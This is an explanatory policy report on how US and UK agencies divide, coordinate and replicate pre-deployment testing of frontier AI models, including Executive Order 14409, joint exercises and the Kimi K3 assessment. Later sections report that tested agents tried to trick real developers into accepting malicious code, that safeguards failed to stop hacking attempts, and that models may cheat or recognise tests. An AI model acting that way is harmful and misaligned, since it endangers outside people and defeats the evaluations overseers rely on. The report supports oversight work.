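The comparison fails because the British and American testing institutes lack the FAA's legal power. An airline can't carry passengers in an aircraft the FAA hasn't certified, and the FAA can take back the authority it gives a manufacturer's approved employees. The institutes can't block a model's release. If they let developers run the tests for them, they would give up some of the little independent checking they do, and they would have no certificate to withhold if the work was poor.

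AI companies also have far fewer standards to certify against. Stein and colleagues counted 345 international aerospace standards, totalling about 3,450 pages. An engineer at an aircraft company can compare a part with a written requirement, and an FAA inspector can repeat the comparison. Nobody has agreed what score on a cyber range would make a model too dangerous to release, so an AI company's staff would have to rely on their own judgement when their employer's interest in the result is strongest. Delegation might work sooner for tests with a settled method and a clear pass mark, such as standard sets of questions, than for the search for new ways to attack a model.

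## How do agencies within one government share the work, and how independent are they?

Several agencies share the US government's work on testing AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, has the main say on which models are good enough at hacking to need an early review. The Commerce Department's testing centre has standing agreements with the developers. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and several White House offices are also involved. These bodies answer to different people. Developers take part voluntarily, whichever agency asks.

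### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to each agency

President Trump set out much of this division of work in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. He gave three officials 60 days to set up a system for reviewing powerful models: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of CISA, which helps protect civilian networks).

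Their first task was to design a classified benchmarking process to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. A model that reaches the process's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the president's assistant for science and technology, CISA's director and others at the War Department.

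The order isn't entirely clear about what the NSA's director determines. The mention of the director comes straight after a sentence about the threshold, so read literally, the director decides only where the threshold is, and someone else could decide whether a particular model has crossed it. But the agency that sets a secret threshold is the obvious one to apply it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as giving the NSA both jobs.

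The officials' second task was to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

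The 30-day period comes before a model's limited release, which may be well before its public release. If a developer first gives a model to selected companies, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, government testers would see it before those companies. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

The Commerce Department has a smaller role. The three officials must consult it, through NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework. The NSA's director must consult other agencies on the determination, but not Commerce, although Commerce's centre had been testing unreleased models since 2024.

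Trump included a clause that bars using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. A writer for Just Security, an online law journal, argued that he couldn't lawfully have created such a system anyway without a statute, and the order cites none.

The order also provided no new money, so agencies must carry it out with whatever Congress appropriates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), this left unclear what resources agencies had to develop the benchmark and which organisations should do the technical work.

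### The Commerce Department's own testing

The Commerce centre, called CAISI when Trump signed the order, already had a broader job than advising on a cyber benchmark. It is the US government's main contact for companies on testing, joint research and best practices for commercial AI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Its agreements with developers, including the three it signed in May 2026, cover tests before and after release.

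Specialists from other agencies can join these tests through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The government's experts on hacking, pathogens and nuclear weapons work in different departments, and a developer wouldn't want to negotiate with each department or give each one a copy of an unreleased model. With a taskforce, the developer can make one agreement and the experts can come to the centre.

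The order largely reversed the agencies' roles on cyber risks. In 2024, the Commerce institute's staff tested OpenAI's o1, and experts from the NSA and CISA reviewed the records. Under the order, the NSA and CISA are in charge of the benchmark and Commerce advises. The finished framework may give the centre a larger role than the order does. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described the centre as having a role in the framework but didn't explain what it was.

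### Overlaps and gaps

The table shows the status of the main tasks in autumn 2026. One of them comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which Trump signed three days after the order.

| Agency | Task | Subject | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and determines the threshold for covered models | Cyber | Executive Order 14409 |
| CISA | Helps design the benchmark and advises the NSA's director | Cyber | Executive Order 14409 |
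| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Cyber | Executive Order 14409 |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmark and the framework | Cyber | Executive Order 14409 |
| CAISSI, part of NIST | Tests models before and after release, with experts from other agencies | Cyber, biological and chemical | Commerce secretary's instructions of June 2025; voluntary agreements |
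| National Nuclear Security Administration | Red-teamed Claude models and helped Anthropic build a classifier | Nuclear | Voluntary partnership with Anthropic |
| War and Energy departments, director of national intelligence, NSA's AI Security Center | Work with industry on security, possibly including joint tests | Security of data centres and AI technology | NSPM-11 |
| General Services Administration | Develops evaluation methods with the Commerce centre | AI systems for government use | Partnership of March 2026 |

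Five of the eight rows concern hacking. A developer that has an agreement with CAISI and also joins the framework might have to give the same model to two sets of testers, and the order does not settle whether one test can count for both. There may be another overlap within NIST, which in July introduced a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

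Biological risk is the most serious gap. If a model were mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, it wouldn't reach a cyber threshold, so it wouldn't be a covered frontier model and the framework's 30-day access wouldn't apply. CAISSI could still test it, since its remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but only if the developer agreed. No public threshold defines how much biological help is too much. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that Josh Gottheimer's bill for compulsory NSA reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

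The Commerce centre still works on risks that the order leaves out. On 28 October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Someone still has to run the tests and decide what score is worrying.

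Models that a company keeps for itself, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, could also escape review. The order lets developers ask about any model under development, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, which these models may never have.

The Congressional Research Service said the system could also miss a danger if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short. It warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

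### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), the tests assess how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

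The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House didn't release it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it would help developers train for the test and could show a foreign government which abilities worry the United States most. These reasons don't obviously apply to an unclassified document about how the government and developers will work together. For example, the order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and limits on how the government uses a model. Publishing those terms would let a smaller developer see what it was agreeing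 to, without revealing any test.

The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. Outsiders can't check that claim against the framework's terms, and Conner pointed out that they don't even know which models it covers.

### Testing what the government buys

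Agencies also test AI systems they want to use themselves. An official who wants software to sort benefit claims needs to know whether it makes mistakes, protects personal data and works with the agency's other systems. The official has much less need to know whether the underlying model could hack into a power company. The product may also have been on sale for months, so such a test often isn't a pre-deployment test.

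In March 2026, CAISI partnered with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems. For national security agencies, NSPM-11 also requires that the systems they adopt be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law. The memorandum also directs these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

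As a customer, the government can refuse to buy a product that fails its tests, a power it lacks when it reviews a model before release. The developer loses that sale but can still sell to everyone else. Congress can also set purchasing rules without requiring any test. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models.

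A good result in a test that an agency runs before buying a model is weak evidence that the model is safe for the public. The agency will usually try the product as its staff would use it, with the safeguards on, while testers looking for dangerous capabilities often need a version with reduced safeguards. The two kinds of testing can share methods, such as ways of recording what an AI agent does, but at a centre as small as CAISI they also compete for staff.

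### Leadership, publication and money at the Commerce centre

The centre had three leaders in 2026. In April, a new director lost the job within days of starting, AP reported. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, took over and resigned three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

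Such turnover is a particular problem for a body that relies on voluntary agreements, because someone senior has to persuade companies to provide unreleased models and may have to defend staff when a company dislikes a result. An acting director who also has to run all of NIST has less time to do this.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre, so the reason remains unknown. The centre might have had too few staff to write the reports, officials might have decided that more of the results were secret, or someone might have wanted to avoid embarrassing a company.

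The government still publishes a little on AI risks. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published joint guidance on AI agents that get out of control, and Scale published its chemistry benchmark. Neither publication gives the centre's findings on a particular model, so outsiders can't compare American results with British ones or find out whether a developer released a model despite a warning.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, called the centre a "bit player" in current debates about AI and its British counterpart far larger and more powerful. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may prefer a civilian tester it already works with to an intelligence agency or a regulator, but the request is also some evidence that it finds the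 centre's tests useful.

The centre was renamed CAISSI in the autumn, which matters less than these problems because its official tasks hardly changed, but the renaming shows how little protection the centre has. Trump rescinded the Biden order that led to its creation on the day he took office in 2025, and the centre has since relied on instructions from the commerce secretary. Trump's September order on "super intelligence" applies only to "non-statutory documents", according to Crowell & Moring, so it couldn't have changed the centre's name if Congress had written that name into law. The administration could probably also narrow the centre's work without Congress.

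### Would moving closer to the White House help?

In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

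AP's account, published on 8 November, differs slightly. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories agree on the direction of the change, but both rely on unnamed people, and neither establishes that a formal transfer took place.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make policy. The critics have reason to worry, because Trump asked AI companies in September to practise "tremendous self-policing", and a damaging test result soon after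 a company promised this would embarrass both him and the company. If staff report informally, there may also be no record of who asked them to change a finding.

Supporters of the move argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

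The wording of Executive Order 14409 supports this argument. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, Cairncross, and the president's assistant for science and technology, Kratsios, about covered models, but need not consult the Commerce Department. If the centre's leaders worked for Cairncross and Kratsios, its test results could feed directly into a decision in which the order otherwise gives the centre no role.

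The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it, and AP still reported the budget as $10 million in November. Moving three senior people could leave the centre worse off if nobody replaced them.

The centre had little independence to lose. While it was under the Commerce Department, one director lost the job within days, and the commerce secretary decided what the centre worked on. The department also had its own dispute with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the centre tests. In June, it temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company. A law requiring the centre to publish its results, with exceptions for secrets, would protect its findings better than keeping its staff in the department.

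The division of work may soon change again. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with others including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

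Kupor said the White House AI task force is considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He didn't say which agency would do the checking.

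Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael for the force shows the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, objects that under the order the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch its mistakes. For example, a fault in the NSA's software might stop a model from using an essential hacking tool, and the NSA might conclude from the low score that the model was below the threshold. A second team with access to the tests could find the fault, but the order doesn't provide for one.

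The NSA might also use the models it reviews. Part of its job is to break into foreign networks, so a model that is very good at hacking could be useful to it. NSPM-11 encourages national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models. This gives the NSA an interest in the outcome of its reviews, though it doesn't mean the agency would misjudge a model. The order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but any restrictions would be in the unpublished framework.

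As a remedy, the federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are research organisations that the government pays for but universities or nonprofits run. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The War Department would choose qualified centres to assess models, and government agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for checking the security of cloud services.

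These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and existing government contracts, so they could start sooner than a new agency. They also don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable.

The proposal protects better against pressure from developers than against pressure from the NSA. The NSA is part of the War Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. An assessor that hoped to keep its contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark was wrong. A full outside assessment might also take up much of the review, which lasts at most 30 days. The assessors could avoid that by checking the benchmark in advance on models already on the market.

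The federation's second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive covered models early. Early access is valuable because, for example, a bank that has a powerful model before criminals do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, so a company that the government turns down can't tell whether the decision was fair. Publishing them would give the Commerce Department a defined job that suits its experience in writing standards, without requiring it to reveal anything about the secret benchmark.

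The Federation of American Scientists has separately proposed a new research laboratory for the Commerce Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that the laboratory could compete with companies for staff more easily than a traditional government office can. It would develop benchmarks, study how to evaluate models, and help identify security risks. This would address the Commerce centre's staff shortage more directly than a move to the White House would, but it would need funding.

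### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, the testing institute and the cyber defence agency also belong to different parts of government. UK AISI is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. UK AISI runs the tests and publishes many of the results, while the NCSC has helped design tests and advise organisations.

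The NCSC contributes specialist knowledge but has no public role in deciding which models UK AISI examines. Outsiders can read how UK AISI measured a model's hacking ability and dispute its conclusions, which they can't do with the NSA's benchmark. This is limited evidence against the view that security agencies must control cyber testing because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. UK AISI has far more money than the American centre, though, so its success can't be due only to how Britain divides the work.

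British testers aren't independent of politicians either. UK AISI is part of a ministry, and ministers narrowed its remit when they renamed it in 2025. The institute also relies on the goodwill of American companies for early access to their models, and those companies may now have to consider what their own government wants. Conner listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access.

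## When is repeated testing wasteful, and how do testers coordinate?

When two institutes test the same unreleased model, the second test may waste a week of scarce access, or it may catch something the first one missed. Unplanned duplication happens when neither institute knows what the other is doing. Both might run the same public hacking challenges with similar software and learn little more than one would have learned alone. In a replication, a second tester deliberately repeats a test to check the first result. Because it knows what the first tester did, the two can work out why their results differ.

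Even unplanned duplication has some value. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that institutes that avoid all duplication could create a research "monoculture", in which they all depend on the same methods.

### What a second test costs and what it adds

The numbers in the next two examples are hypothetical. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and three institutes want to test all of them. If the institutes work separately, they run 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests a year. If they divide the models among themselves and use each other's results, they run 20.

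Each developer would then go through 4 tests a year instead of 12. For each test, it may have to prepare a version of the model with reduced safeguards, answer questions and study the findings, often in the last weeks before a launch. The institutes would also have more time for each model. An institute that tests all 20 models must start a new one about every two and a half weeks, while one that leads on a third of them has nearly eight weeks for each. It could use the extra time to design better tasks, but it would still need the developer to provide the model for longer than a few days.

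The drawback is that nobody checks the lead institute's work. How much this matters depends on how often testers miss things, and whether they miss the same things. Suppose each of two testers misses a particular flaw with probability m, and their misses have a correlation of r. The probability that both miss it is:

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the probability that both miss the flaw if their misses are unrelated (r = 0). The second term adds the effect of shared blind spots. If r = 1, the testers always miss the same flaws and the formula gives m, so the second tester adds nothing. For m = 0.4, the results are:

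| Correlation r | Probability that both miss the flaw | Share of the first tester's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% |

At r = 0.5, the second test costs as much as it does at r = 0 but catches only half as many of the flaws the first test missed. A second tester therefore helps most when its methods differ from the first tester's, but it must also be competent. If it missed 80% of flaws, independently of the first tester, 32% of flaws would get past both, slightly more than the 28% with a good second tester at r = 0.5.

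Testers can't easily measure m and r, because they would need a complete list of flaws, including the ones everybody missed. They could roughly estimate both by planting flaws in a system and seeing which teams find them.

The formula covers only missed flaws. If the first tester reports something surprising, the second should start with the same method to check whether the result was a fluke.

Institutes could avoid most repeated testing and still check some of each other's results. If one institute led on each of the 20 models and a second examined only the five that seemed most dangerous, they would run 25 tests. The second institute could concentrate on risks where the lead had found nothing. When the British and American institutes tested models jointly in 2024, each ran its own tests on the same models, which probably made them less likely to miss the same problems.

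### Ways to coordinate

A shared calendar would show when each model is due and which institute will lead. The lead would run the standard tests, and the others would test whatever it hadn't covered. This would prevent most unplanned duplication, but it is hard to arrange before a release because launch dates are commercially sensitive and can change at short notice. A developer that takes part voluntarily also decides which institutes get its model, so it could offer the lead to the least demanding one.

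Institutes can also drop tests that wouldn't affect any decision. INESIA, the French institute, advises testers to first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Light tests would come first, as in UK AISI's tiered plan of 2024. If one institute led on each model, the others could use its light tests to decide where a second test was worthwhile.

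Common reporting formats are easier to arrange because they require institutes to reveal few secrets. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that every report include at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. With this information, a second tester can repeat the work and a reader can compare two results. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If another institute reports 87% for a rival model, the difference may be due to chance.

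Shared software makes tests easier to repeat. AISI made its testing software, Inspect, open source in April 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets it use tools and can have another model grade its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of public testing bodies, recommends such software in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) because testers who write all their own software are more likely to make mistakes.

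However, institutes that share software or tasks also share any faults in them, which raises r. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from InterCode, a public set of 79 hacking tasks. The instructions for one task mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of this error. A second institute using the same task could have got the same low score and wrongly taken it as confirmation.

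Institutes can also exchange transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test. A second institute can then check the scoring without the computing costs of running the model or further access from the developer. NAAIMES advises testers to keep complete logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, and to record the model version, settings and version of the testing code. But a transcript can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt, so it's a poor way to check whether the first tester tried hard enough.

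If test questions are kept secret, they stay out of the training data for later models. Withholding only a few isn't enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. ISED therefore concludes that testers must withhold a large proportion of their questions to reduce this risk substantially, and suggests that public institutes are well suited to hold them.

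NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform, which it unveiled in July 2026, could provide such a set because it grades models on what Kelley calls "exclusive data". Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, but its owner can lend it to a trusted institute or run it on request for other governments.

Institutes would save the most by accepting each other's results. An American tester that accepted a British cyber-range score wouldn't have to run the range at all. It would first need to know which version of the model the British testers had, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time and computing they used. It could then repeat a small sample of tasks as a check. NAAIMES recommends a similar check to catch faulty copies of a model. Before a full run, testers compare early results with scores from the developer or other testers and investigate any large difference.

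A second institute can more safely accept the first's report of a successful attack than a report that nothing went wrong, as is also true of developers' own results. If the first institute found nothing, the second would learn more by trying different methods.

### What stops testers from sharing

If an institute passes on a developer's trade secrets, the developer may not give it the next model. Thurnherr proposes that before the British and American institutes share information with the whole network of institutes, they ask whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build a more powerful system or threaten national security.

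If the answer to both questions is no, Thurnherr would have the institutes share the information by default. Examples include evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute. The institutes would decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and, once a model is public, its pre-deployment results. Before release, they wouldn't normally share the model or its results with the whole network, although they might share them with a trusted ally.

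Under this scheme, the large network could agree on methods, but small groups of governments would have to plan tests of unreleased models. Thurnherr calls the scheme provisional, and the unpublished White House framework of August 2026 may add further limits.

Classified tests are harder to coordinate. The NSA's cyber benchmark is secret, so British testers can't check how it compares with their own unless the American government lets them see it. ISED suggests that the owner of a secret test at least explain how it built and checked the test, and perhaps provide artificial examples. The US nuclear weapons agency did something similar when it gave Anthropic example prompts in place of its best test data.

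Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If a set of questions leaks, every institute that uses it loses that test. A leaked list of jailbreaks would give attackers instructions. ISED addresses this risk by preparing a general account for the public, a more detailed one for governments and other trusted bodies, and the full list of weaknesses for the developer, which has to fix them.

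### The international network

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

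The members cooperate but also pursue national goals. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. American developers could benefit if shared standards resemble the ones they already follow.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance. It is intended mostly for private evaluators and covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions, mainly to measure capability. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies, how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results, and it refers testers elsewhere for most of what they need to know about agents. It therefore leaves out much of what governments examine before a release. UK AISI says the members will give particular attention to agents next.

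### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The network has also tested models jointly, and published its third joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists Japan as another leader and gives the main aim as improving testing methods, not ranking models.

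For the work on fraud and leaks, the institutes adapted tasks from public datasets, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as asking the agent to post messages from a file when one of them included a password. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, with 156 tasks in each. Two models then attempted them with simulated tools, so nothing they did had real effects.

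The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so a failure didn't always mean that the agent had done harm. Singapore ran each model only once in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

Two other models and a group of people graded the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The grading models were usually more lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Two institutes that relied on the same grading model would share such mistakes, so a second institute that wants an independent check should use people or at least a different model.

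The hacking tests are a good example of how to divide work. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute tested the same two open-source models on the same two public sets of tasks, InterCode and the harder Cybench. They first ran the models with the same basic settings to check that their setups were consistent. Each then changed different settings, such as the tools, the prompts or how random the model's answers were. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The American centre took no part, but the others used its software version of Cybench.

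Seah and colleagues found that the choice of task set affected the scores far more than the settings did. Changing the prompts or removing a single tool had no significant effect, although more randomness made one model perform worse. Ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty about the success rate than five, so testers in a similar position could halve the number of runs.

On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Two institutes that each gave the same model one attempt at each task could therefore disagree about many tasks by chance. They should run the tasks several more times before looking for a difference in their methods.

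Shared advice of this kind goes out of date. In the 2025 exercise, the models gained little from using more than a million tokens per attempt. By 2026, scores on UK AISI's cyber ranges were still rising at 100 million tokens, so an institute that had kept to the earlier limit would have badly underrated the newest models.

### Who gets to run the tests?

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied what each member did in the network's three published exercises: the one on agents, a pilot by the United States, Britain and Singapore in November 2024, and one on languages and hacking in February 2025. In all three, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

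Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises. In the agent exercise, Kenya's staff designed tasks on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and decided how to score them. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether either country chose its role.

The comparison of 60 tests with 20 leaves out this drawback. An institute that never runs a model may not develop the skills to check the lead's work. It also has little control over the tools, even when it is best placed to notice their faults. For example, the grading models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but Singapore had designed the grading, while the Kiswahili speakers were in Kenya. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least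 one part of an exercise. The institutes would save less, but more of them could run a replication later.

As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise by the network after the one on agents. Smaller groups have continued the work. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up on the leaks with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examines how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Two institutes can agree on a plan more easily than ten can, and both can participate fully.

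### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July. The model was already public, so this wasn't pre-deployment testing, but it came before the irreversible step of letting anyone download Kimi K3 and run it outside Moonshot's control.

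The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench is a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
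| Average progress in "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In June, GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 beat it on both tests but was still well behind the best American models. It completed the whole network attack in 1 of 10 runs. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to hack in either test.

Both governments got an early answer from a single assessment. But CAISI presents the institutes as one team and doesn't say which one ran which test, so outsiders can't tell whether one checked the other's work. The assessment is also preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

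These uncertainties made Kimi K3 a good candidate for replication. The UK AI Security Institute planned to test the model again with its usual cyber tasks once the weights were public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released them. Any institute with enough computing power could then repeat the tests without asking the company for access.

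### Britain's agreements with other countries

Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them, exchange findings and let experts move between the two. An agreement with Australia's institute followed on 25 May 2026. AISI describes it as a plan to collaborate on best practices and share research findings, and doesn't mention shared access to models. On 30 June, Britain and Germany published a joint statement on ensuring that governments understand and manage the risks of advanced AI. Germany takes part in NAAIMES only through the European Union, so the statement gives it a direct link to the British institute.

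These agreements fit Thurnherr's advice to share methods widely but unreleased models with very few parties. Most of the leading American developers already deal with the American centre, so sharing models with it adds less risk of a leak than sharing them with a government that has never had access.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic object to the differences?

The business publication Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "repeated their objections" to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The article is undated and gives no quotation, document or named source for the claim, so it remains unconfirmed. It also wrongly says Britain founded its institute in 2024 rather than 2023. In September 2025, both companies published favourable accounts of their work with the two institutes, though they may have complained in private.

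A complaint that repeated testing is wasteful would be partly justified. When two institutes ask for the same information in different forms, the developer does extra work that doesn't help find flaws. Thurnherr similarly argues that common standards would let companies spend their time on safety instead of conflicting demands.

A second test is most useful when its methods differ from the first. NAAIMES recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way when comparing models, but lets them adapt their prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. The British and American institutes could similarly agree on how to mark and report a test while each continued to attack the model in its own way.

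## What can make a government test unreliable or unsafe?

A government test can give a wrong result if the testers spend too little on it, if the model cheats or recognises that it is being tested, or if someone changes the model afterwards. A test can also harm people who aren't involved in it. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code.

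### Too little computing budget

Testers usually cap the tokens an agent can use on a task to limit the cost. They count an agent that reaches the cap as having failed, even if it would have finished with more tokens.

In mid-2026, UK AISI reported that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Suppose an old model solves 30% of tasks under either a low or a high cap, while a new model solves 35% under the low cap and 70% under the high one. A tester who used only the low cap would report almost no progress, and a government might think it had years to prepare.

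Testers can't be sure that any token cap is high enough. On UK AISI's simulated company network, scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Testers can base the cap on the likely attacker, since a foreign intelligence service can spend far more than a petty criminal. They can also report scores at several caps so readers can see whether scores have levelled off.

### Cheating

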